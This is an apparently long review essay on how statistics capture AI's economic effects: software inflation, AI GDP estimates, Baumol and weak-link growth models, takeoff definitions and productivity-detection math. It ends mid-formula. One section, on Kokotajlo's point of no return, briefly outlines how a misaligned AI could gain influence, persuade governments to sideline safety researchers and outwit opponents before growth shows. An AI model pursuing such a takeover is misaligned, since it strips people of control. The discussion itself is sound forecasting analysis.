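The category "computer software and accessories" makes up only 1.2% of core consumer spending, which excludes food and energy. Yet it added about two thirds of a percentage point to core inflation, which was 4.4% over those months. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), examines how much of that contribution was measurement error.

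One possible error is a mismatch between categories. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the consumer spending figures, takes this price index from the CPI, but the CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs and the spending category does not. Demand from AI data centres had pushed up memory prices, and the price of the best-selling flash drives rose 69% in four months. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage media make up 30% of the CPI category and contributed 21 points of the 73% rise, and subtracting those points leaves 52%.

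However, that 52% is misleading because it is software's contribution to an index in which software had a weight of only 70%. In a category with no storage media, software should have the full weight, and its own price rose by 52 ÷ 0.70, or 74%. Barbarino and colleagues also calculate this figure, but only as a step towards the next adjustment. Storage media and software prices rose at about the same rate, so removing the mismatch explains almost none of the increase.

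The other possible error is unmeasured quality. Statisticians do not explicitly adjust for quality in consumer software, although much of it now includes AI features. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three leading AI models on a range of benchmarks and found that they improved by an average of 39% over the four months. They then assumed that a quarter of this improvement reached consumer software. On that assumption, software improved by about 10% in four months, or 33% at an annual rate, and adjusting for quality reduces its price rise from 74% to 31% (1.74 ÷ 1.33).

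| Treatment | Category price change, as reported in the note | Core inflation, as reported in the note | Price change for software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 73% | 4.4% | – |
| Without storage media | 52% | 4.2% | 74% |
| Also counting a quarter of AI gains as quality | 22% | 4.0% | 31% |
| Also counting half | 1% | 3.7% | 2% |
| Also counting all | – | – | −36% |

The last column uses the note's method with software at full weight. Software prices rose 74% or fell 36% a year, depending on how much of the benchmark gains one counts. Barbarino and colleagues offer the quarter as an illustration and have no data on what the improvements were worth to buyers. The quarter could be far too high, since the category includes video games and phone apps that a better language model may not improve. Percentage gains in scores are also a poor measure of value, because a rise from 10%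 to 20% on a test counts as a doubling, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as a gain of an eighth.

Some of the measured price rise may be a rise in quantity. A software company that adds AI to a fixed-price subscription has to pay for every query. If customers use the AI more and the company raises the subscription price to cover the cost, the customers are buying more computing, but statisticians record only a higher price.

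Reducing the figure for software, a small category, from 73% to 31% would lower core inflation by about 0.3 points. Core consumer spending is roughly 60% of GDP, so measured real GDP growth would rise by about 0.2 points at an annual rate.

Two things limit the importance of this episode. Over a full twelve months, the category added only 0.1 points to core inflation. Its 1.2% weight in core spending is also doubtful, because the CPI, which relies on what households report, gives the same category only 0.035%. If software companies mistakenly report some sales for work use as sales to households, the category's effects on core inflation and real consumption are smaller than these figures suggest.

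### Measuring AI from its electricity

Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use, rather than from official categories. They use the power each type of chip draws to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by hourly rental prices. They estimate US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing output grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more per dollar.

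As a check, they also estimated spending from worldwide chip sales. For 2025 the two methods give similar growth, 142% from electricity and 166% from chip sales. For 2024 the figures are 145% and 291%, which are not very close even allowing for the difference between the US and the world.

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing between training models and running them for users (inference), so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split. They then adjust each half for quality:

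- **Inference.** The lowest price per token at a given level of performance fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also grew 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a complete answer fell 16-fold, or 94%. With spending up 2.4-fold, real output grew about 39-fold a year.
- **Training.** The computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. Combined with the tripling of physical computing, this gives growth of about 8.8-fold a year.

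Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 24-fold growth in AI output is the simple average of 39 and 8.8. A chained index would give about 19-fold from the same inputs. The choice of deflator affects the estimate much more. They apply the price of the cheapest adequate model to all spending on inference, although many buyers pay more, and they assume that providers' profit margins stayed the same.

### An "AI GDP" of $250 billion

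To measure the whole sector, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island. The island imports electricity and labour, exports AI services, and invests in its own models. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

| Component, 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
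| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Nominal AI GDP rose by $148 billion in 2025, about 0.5% of US GDP. This may be the paper's most useful figure for judging AI's direct contribution to growth, because it needs no deflator. But it is uncertain, since the 2025 figure for services, $164 billion, is the estimated cost of inference multiplied by 1.5 to allow for profit and other costs. The same method gives $68 billion for 2024, when the main developers earned about $7 billion in the US from generative AI. Free use and AI that companies run inside their own products may explain part of the gap.

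Real AI GDP grew about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, or about 27-fold each year. It grew faster than AI output because the electricity and labour that Korinek and McKelvey subtract from output grew much more slowly than the AI services.

### The upper bound of 2 and 4 points

Treating AI computing as a final product whose real output grew 24-fold a year roughly reproduces Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for AI's contribution to US growth, but the result depends heavily on the weights:

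| Weights | Points added in 2024 | Points added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's spending | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Current year's spending | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Geometric mean of the two (Fisher index) | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Spending shares updated continuously | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The first row's figure for 2024, 3.0 points, is AI computing's share of GDP in 2023 (about 0.13%) multiplied by its increase of nearly 2,300%. The second row values the same increase at the much lower prices of 2024, so it adds very little. Official US GDP uses the Fisher index in the third row, which rounds to 2 and 4 points.

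For most products the choice of weights hardly matters, because prices and quantities change little in a year, but for AI the first two rows differ by a factor of ten. AI's share of spending more than doubled within each year, which is a good reason to prefer weights that track the share as it changes. Using those weights would more than halve the bound.

### Why $31 trillion is not a share of the economy

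Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI GDP, measured in 2023 prices, was $42 billion in 2023 and $31.2 trillion in 2025. The whole US economy produced about $31 trillion in 2025, but the similar totals don't mean that AI had become as large as the rest of the economy, because the AI figure values 2025 output at 2023 prices.

The $31.2 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. Nobody would have bought that much at those prices, and buyers in 2025 paid about 1/125 as much. In current prices, the sector's share was 0.8%. Light gives a similar result. Its relative price has fallen 3,400-fold since 1800, so a household that spent $100 on lighting in 1992 would appear to consume $340,000 worth at the relative prices of 1800.

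The choice of base year is also arbitrary. In 2025 prices, real AI GDP grew from $0.3 billion to $251 billion. Changing the base year leaves the growth rate the same, but AI no longer looks as large as the US economy. A chained series can measure growth but not shares of GDP, because its components do not add up to the total when relative prices change this much.

### What statistical agencies are changing

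Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no line for AI. The detailed product tables behind GDP distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade, but they always group AI with other products.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard, makes AI a separate type of software and recommends recording data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. Corrado's (2025) *Review of “Making AI Count”* calls the separate AI category "next to useless" because companies now build AI into existing products. If Microsoft adds an AI assistant to Office, statisticians could reasonably record an improvement in office software, but they would count the same assistant as AI if it were sold separately. Growth in the new category would then partly reflect how companies package their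 products.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis is working on a separate account that would collect AI activity from across existing industries. In June, the Bureau's director promised to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year (Arora 2026). They will cover activities such as data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Highfill and colleagues expect such accounts to rely on private data and company reports at first, because new government surveys would take many years. In Britain, the ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a similar plan.

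Until then, researchers at the Bureau have to look for AI's effects indirectly. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, the heavy users' prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than expected from that comparison. ChatGPT launched only at the end of 2022, so other differences between the industries may explain much of this. Highfill and Samuels do not claim AI was the cause. They want data on what each industry spends on AI and a deflator that holds AI's quality constant.

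Coyle and Poquiz also want agencies to record which AI services firms buy. Two British government surveys found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically don't cover how much firms spend on it or what they use it for. Coyle and Poquiz would add questions about which tasks workers do and how long each task takes. If an AI system drafts routine articles and a journalist checks them, the journalist's job title stays the same, so only a survey of tasks would show the change. For public services, they propose measuring results, such as whether patients recover, instead of costs.

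Corrado agrees that more detail would help but gives more weight to improving the capital and productivity data that economists already use. Corrado and colleagues estimate that software and software research account for about half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024. This shows that economists can use existing accounts to detect a technology's effects, though the estimate covers all software and can't isolate AI.

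Brookings proposes an index of AI use by industry and region, based on the tokens that AI companies already count for billing. It could be published long before the national accounts change. But a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens for the same task, so the index could rise without firms getting any more work done.

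## Could technology speed up while GDP growth barely changes?

Even if statistical agencies recorded every price and quantity correctly, including those of AI, technology could speed up without raising GDP growth for long, because of how statisticians average the growth of different products.

### An average weighted by spending

Ignoring trade and investment, real GDP growth is roughly

growth of real GDP = sum over products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

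If half of spending goes on products whose output grows 5% a year and half on products whose output grows 1%, GDP grows 3%. If AI raised growth in the first group to 50% a year and spending shares didn't change, GDP growth would rise to 25.5%. But products that become abundant also become cheap, and if people don't want much more of them, their share of spending falls. Once that share reaches 2%, GDP grows only about 2% a year (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1), less than the original 3%.

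The share takes time to fall, and GDP surges in the meantime. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5, the surge lasts about ten years:

| | Fast half's share of spending at end of year | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 3% |
| Year 1 | 40% | 21% |
| Year 5 | 12% | 7% |
| Year 10 | 2% | 2% |

After ten years the economy is 2.2 times its starting size, compared with 1.3 times if growth had stayed at 3%. Anyone who compared only the growth rates before and after would conclude that technology had slowed down.

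Economists call this drag Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written. As other work becomes more productive, musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. A growing share of spending then goes to activities whose productivity hardly rises.

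### Would a sudden jump leave GDP smooth?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump, which would give little weight to whatever AI had made cheap.

In Wentworth's example, people buy three units each of apples and brass at $1 a unit. Brass then becomes ten times cheaper, and people buy five times as much of it. Output triples when valued at the old prices but rises only 36% at the new ones. Since 1996, US statisticians have instead used the geometric mean of the two results (the Fisher index), which here shows output doubling. Wentworth knew of the change but thought it made little difference to the conclusion.

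A larger jump is a better test. Suppose people buy 50 units each of two goods at a price of 1, and one of the goods becomes a hundred times cheaper while purchases of the other stay the same:

| Purchases of the cheaper good | Output at old prices | Output at new prices | Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | +100% | +2% | +43% |
| Rise a hundredfold | 50.5 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |

Even the smaller of these results, 43%, equals twelve years of growth at 3%, so the jump would be obvious. If the price instead fell gradually and buyers responded the same way to each cut, a chained index would rise about 23%, because the good's weight would shrink as its price fell.

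Wentworth's claim works better after the first price drop. If purchases tripled, the cheap good now takes only 3% of spending. If it becomes a hundred times cheaper again and purchases triple again, the Fisher index rises only 3%. Smooth GDP growth is therefore weak evidence about technologies that already take a tiny share of spending, such as transistors. It is stronger evidence that nothing people spend a lot on has suddenly become far more plentiful.

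The falling weight accurately reflects how little buyers would pay for one more unit of something they already have plenty of.

### Weak links

The two rows of the table differ in how easily buyers substitute one product for another. How easily firms can substitute one task for another matters too. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that improve slowly, which they call weak links, hold back everything else. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3.

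In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task, and firms automate it when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so automating a task brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people barely do. From US data since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023.

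These estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" measurement. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the years. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast as this, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The model also has a simple formula for an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP:

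output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, account for a third.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

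The low figures assume that the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards, because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed. If they moved to the jobs people still do and were as productive as the workers already there, labour in those jobs would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. That is still modest for infinitely productive AI, but spread over a decade it would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

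The full model adds research. Ideas improve machines, and automation makes it cheaper to produce more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
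| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

How growth ends up depends on the strength of the feedback between output and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is below one, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

In the private-business simulation, Φ is 0.95 and population grows 1% a year, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%, and if Φ were above one, growth would explode. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, so growth did explode, but income in 2060 was only 19% above trend. The elasticity can therefore determine whether growth ever explodes while making little difference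 to the next few decades, when the speed at which machines improve matters much more.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to weak links. Another critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. Historical data cannot settle this because they come from a period when machines improved at some tasks but could not do others at all. The model implies explosive growth once machines can do everything.

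If Jones and Tonetti are right, slow GDP growth would be an accurate measurement, because the economy would produce only a little more even if AI were impressive at some of the work.

### New goods after full automation

Measured growth could be slow even if machines can do every task and so no weak links remain. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that new products could hold measured growth down.

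A simple version, which Trammell published in 2025, has two goods. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth the same to people. An extra unit of good 1 is worth half as much each time its quantity doubles. At first only good 1 exists and its output grows 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and also makes good 2 possible:

| Period | Productivity growth | GDP growth | GDP growth if good 2 did not exist |
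|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 2% for good 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% for both goods | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 100% for good 1, none for good 2 | 1.5% | 100% |

During the 14 years, people keep buying one unit of good 1 and spend everything else on good 2, until they have 66 units of it. Good 1 then starts getting cheaper. Its price halves each year and people buy twice as much, so it stays at 1/67 of spending and its 100% growth adds only 1.5 points to GDP growth. Good 2 has made everyone better off, but measured growth is 1.5% instead of the 100% it would be without good 2.

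Correcting for new-goods bias would not change this result. Good 2 enters the market at the lowest price at which nobody would buy it, so statisticians miss no consumer surplus at its launch.

The averaging works as it does in Baumol's effect, but the cause is different. Baumol's slow sector is existing services that only people can provide. In Trammell's example, machines make both goods, and the slow one, good 2, exists only because of the advance that automated everything. Trammell accepts that if good 2 had always been possible but too expensive to sell, the example would be a case of Baumol's effect.

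The example assumes that productivity in good 2 stops rising. Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might improve slowly. First, research effort has to cover more products, so each gets less. Second, if producers learn mainly by producing, they learn slowly while a new good is expensive and few people buy it. Neither reason is decisive, since semiconductors were once a new product and improved much faster than older products.

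In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free, yet GDP growth never changes. Books work a little like this. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, the goods closest to becoming free grow fastest but take the smallest share of spending. Share times growth is the same for every good that people still pay for, and as one good becomes free another takes its place, so GDP growth stays constant.

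A weighted average of growth rates tracks how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Otherwise GDP can depend on the order of events. Suppose food output grows 5% a year. String quartets are introduced, their output grows 1% a year, and they later disappear. People end up with as much food as if the quartets had never existed, but recorded GDP is lower.

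People are usually better off in countries with higher GDP, and in later centuries than in earlier ones. Trammell accepts both facts but points out that neither implies that a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

None of this makes slow growth likely. Trammell thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If machines do make everything, a natural central estimate is that growth would be millions of times faster than today's, although it could also be slower. Overall, Trammell thinks there is about a one in two chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, or roughly 30% a year, which would still be far faster than in an ordinary boom.

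### What GDP-based definitions of takeoff would miss

Many forecasters define takeoff by output. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and Cotra's transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration in growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. Using the previous peak excludes rapid recoveries from disasters. The definition also measures output as statistical agencies would if they worked under conditions at least as good as today's, so all the effects of changing weights apply to it too.

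The economy in this section's first table would meet none of these standards. Output of half its products grows 50% a year, but GDP growth peaks at 21% and the economy takes seven years to double. A hundredfold price cut that led people to buy a hundred times as much, worldwide and within a year, would count as explosive growth and a tenfold acceleration. It would also be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output would double within a year without first doubling over four years.

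Definitions that do not use output avoid this problem but must specify what they time. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, uses calendar time alone: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson measures how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He puts the chance that this takes less than three years at about 50%, if AI with general human-level ability arrives by 2100. If only AI research tasks count, the chance falls to about 30%, because AI would reach 20% of those tasks earlier.

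### If the decisive events come first

Kokotajlo objects to output-based definitions because forecasters of AI risk mainly want to know when people will lose most of their ability to reduce that risk, a moment Kokotajlo calls the point of no return. Advances in AI would cause both faster GDP growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays.

Speeding up the world economy requires AI cheap enough to replace many workers, as well as new products, tests and factories. Gaining political influence might require only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI whose goals conflict with people's might only need to persuade governments to ignore the few researchers who want stronger safeguards, without seizing power. People could also use AI to cause harm, or governments could keep their best AI for military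 use and never sell it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. Roodman's series weakens the example, because it shows world output growing about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, roughly four times as fast as in the previous 1,500 years. An observer with good data might have noticed the faster growth before 1700, although probably not before Spain conquered the Aztecs.

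The cost argument also applies only until AI becomes cheap. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but the AI can still outwit its opponents. If its price fell thirteenfold a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has done, an hour would cost about $60 after two years. That would shorten the period in which AI is powerful but too expensive to affect GDP. Two years could still be long enough for the AI to outwit its opponents, and Kokotajlo notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in about that time.

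A common reply is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up somewhat first. Kokotajlo answers that by the time AI can do perhaps 30% of people's tasks, enough to speed up growth noticeably, it may also be able to do whatever a takeover requires. This answer shows that the order is uncertain, which is enough to support the objection.

Weak links make the objection stronger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Growth requires progress on nearly all the links, while an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory has to damage only one.

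Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including smaller accidents that people can learn from, widespread concern about the risk, and several competing AI projects instead of one. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety than GDP is, but much harder to measure. Kokotajlo also considers the stock-market value of leading AI projects a significantly better guide than GDP, because investors can react before the technology spreads.

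### When AI that replaces workers would show in GDP

GDP remains useful because the arguments for slow growth apply least to AI that can replace people throughout the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theory and found that AI able to do people's work typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. Growth speeds up further if AI also does research. Higher output also helps pay for computing, weapons and public services, so faster GDP growth matters even to someone who doubts that GDP measures prosperity.

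The acceleration might be abrupt. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while its output was still too small to affect GDP. A comment on the same post works through the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows 3% a year and AI output triples every year:

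| Time relative to AI matching human output | AI output as share of human output | GDP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years before | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 years before | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 years before | 4% | 5.7% |
| 2 years before | 12% | 11% |
| 1 year before | 34% | 24% |
| The same year | 100% | 53% |
| 1 year after | 291% | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before AI matches human output, then doubles again in the following year. This is just slow enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Growth would leave its normal range about three years before AI matched human output, when AI still produced only 4% as much as people.

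Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector produced about 0.8% of US GDP in 2025. That share lies between the first two rows, but it is not a sign that the economy is on this path, because much of the sector's output helps people work instead of replacing them.

The amount of warning depends on how fast AI output grows. If it rises tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of GDP begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. By then, GDP has grown only about 26% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. GDP growth would be about 4%, 14% and 100% in three successive years.

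## Which measures would show AI speeding up progress, and how soon?

A jump in GDP growth from 4% to 14% in a year would be obvious without a statistical test. A rise of one percentage point would be much harder to distinguish from noise. Some other indicators respond sooner than productivity, but they measure something narrower than technological progress.

### US productivity since 2019

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

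Whether recent productivity growth counts as an acceleration depends on the baseline, because growth from 2007 to 2019 was unusually slow. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average growth since 1947 at 2.1% a year, so recent growth is about normal. Growth also hasn't risen as AI spending has surged. Productivity grew 3.0% in 2024, 2.1% in 2025 and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

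The Bureau often changes its estimates after publication:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate (annual rate) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Estimates of growth over a full year can change almost as much. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had risen 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but by August its estimate was 2.5%. That revision of 0.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the acceleration since 2019. Part of the revision came in March, when the Bureau updated its employment data and found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. It left output unchanged up to the third quarter of 2025, so its estimate of output per hour rose.

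Erik Brynjolfsson used the new job figures to argue in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's benefits had become visible. He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, based partly on forecasts of strong GDP growth in the last quarter. But GDP barely grew that quarter, and the official productivity figure for the year is now 2.1%.

### Is AI behind the recent growth?

Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, doubts that AI started the pickup, which he dates to mid-2022. AI investment was still small then, while Americans had begun to change jobs and start businesses more often. AI could have started contributing later.

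To look for such a contribution, Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth had changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, then compared this change with the share of the sector's firms using AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retailing had a large productivity gain despite little use of AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that helped sectors such as finance and information after 2019.

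The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, offers a different explanation, which is that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Later they could meet demand without hiring much, so output per hour rose without new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year relative to 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. In the late-1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%.

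That contrast is weak evidence against AI as the cause, because AI that replaced workers could also reduce hours without raising output. Comparing industries is more persuasive. CSIS tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 did cut hours more. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, so they can't rule out a later effect.

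If the pickup came from firms no longer employing more workers than they needed, growth should fall back within a few years, because firms can make that change only once. Gains from AI should last or increase. A period of weak growth would not show which explanation is right, though, because the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve can also lower measured growth.

### How many quarters does it take?

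Suppose growth varies randomly from quarter to quarter around a steady average. The size of a typical deviation from that average, its standard deviation, is the noise. The average of *n* quarters has a standard error of noise ÷ √n, because high and low quarters partly cancel out. If a forecaster treats an increase as real once it is at least twice the standard error, then

quarters needed = (2 × noise ÷ increase in growth)²

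Since the start of 2024, quarterly productivity growth has ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% at annual rates, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That is a short sample without a recession, so the table also shows the result for 3 points:

| Increase in annual growth | Quarters needed if noise is 2 points | If noise is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 points (Acemoglu's estimate for AI) | About 4,400 | 10,000 |
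| 0.7 points (the rise since 2019) | 33 | 74 |
| 1 point (low end of Anthropic's revised estimate) | 16 | 36 |
| 1.8 points (Merali's estimate) | 5 | 12 |
| 3 points | 2 | 4 |

If Acemoglu is right, AI's effect would take more than a thousand years to detect in productivity statistics. The recent pickup is also too small to be sure of. It has lasted about 17 quarters, since mid-2022, and a rise of 0.7 points over that time is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in 13.

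The table assumes that the forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly. If they estimate it from the 48 quarters between 2007 and 2019, and the noise is 2 points, they need 24 quarters instead of 16 to detect a one-point rise, and 102 instead of 33 to detect a 0.7-point rise. A real increase has only an even chance of passing the test after the number of quarters shown in the table. Raising that chance to about five in six takes 2.25 times as long.

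Successive quarters are not independent either. If firms' output is recorded a quarter late, one quarter looks too weak and the next too strong, and the errors cancel faster than the formula assumes. A business cycle can keep growth high or low for years, so its effects average out more slowly than the formula assumes.

### The 1990s acceleration

Around 1995, productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to more than 3%. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, 2007) found that forecasters hardly raised their long-run projections until about 1999, when almost half the boom was over.

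For a rise of 1.8 points the formula gives between 5 and 12 quarters, so forecasters took longer than it implies. One reason is that early official figures understated the boom, and another is that several short bursts of growth had faded in the previous two decades. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes the forecasts well. Each quarter, forecasters move their estimate of the trend a small fraction of the way towards the latest figure. At 2.5% a quarter, they need almost seven years to recognise half of a permanent change. Such caution is sensible when growth is noisy, but it would be dangerous if AI could transform the economy within a few years.

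Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan suspected as early as 1996 that productivity growth was accelerating. Profits were rising although firms were not raising prices much, which was hard to reconcile with the weak productivity growth in the official data. Comparing several indicators in this way can reveal a change sooner than waiting for one of them to become conclusive.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus proposed a set of such comparisons in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He imagined an economy in which computers and software can replace labour so easily that firms keep buying more of them. Growth eventually explodes because machines can multiply much faster than people. Several things should happen on the way:

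- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The capital stock grows faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing part of that stock.

Growth could also speed up from the demand side if consumers spent a rising share of their income on the products whose prices fall fastest. That would be the reverse of Baumol's effect.

Most of the tests were negative on data from before generative AI, and the trends that did point towards explosive growth were slow enough to put it many decades away. The tests are most useful together, because a data-centre boom would increase the stock of computers whether or not they were useful, but would not raise productivity growth for long.

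One of the signs, a falling labour share of income, has recently become stronger. In US business outside farming, the share fell from 53.8% at the end of 2025 to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. However, much of the fall is due to prices. In the second quarter of 2026, the prices businesses charged rose at an annual rate of 7.0% while hourly pay rose 2.7%. Profits, taxes and other non-wage income per unit of output rose 14%. Prices could outpace pay like this without AI replacing anyone, so a few quarters of falling labour share are not good evidence of automation.

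### AI's share of income

Capital's share of income covers everything from office blocks to patents. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the part that goes to AI capital, meaning software, trained models, data and the computers that run them. If firms outside the AI industry start replacing labour with AI, this share should rise in their industries.

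AI's share of income is hard to measure because most firms rent AI through the cloud, and the accounts record rent as an ordinary cost. Suppose a retailer's value added is $100, of which $60 goes to workers, $10 to AI capital it owns and $30 to other capital. If it rents the same AI for $10 instead, its value added falls to $90. AI's share of the retailer's income drops from 10% to zero and labour's share rises from 60% to 67%, although the shop works as before. The $10 now appears as the cloud company's income.

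For the whole economy, the two errors roughly cancel out. But an analyst looking at each industry separately would conclude that AI was making the AI industry rich and having little effect elsewhere. The new international accounting rules let some firms with long-term contracts for dedicated equipment count that equipment as their own capital, but the rules do not cover paying by use, which is how most firms buy AI.

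Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of US business income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software. When they add cloud payments back to the industries that use the services, the share in those industries rises noticeably faster. They cannot separate AI from other cloud services, and their data end in 2024.

Even a perfectly measured share could fall as AI spreads. In a model with only AI capital and labour, the ratio of their incomes is

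AI income ÷ labour income = constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

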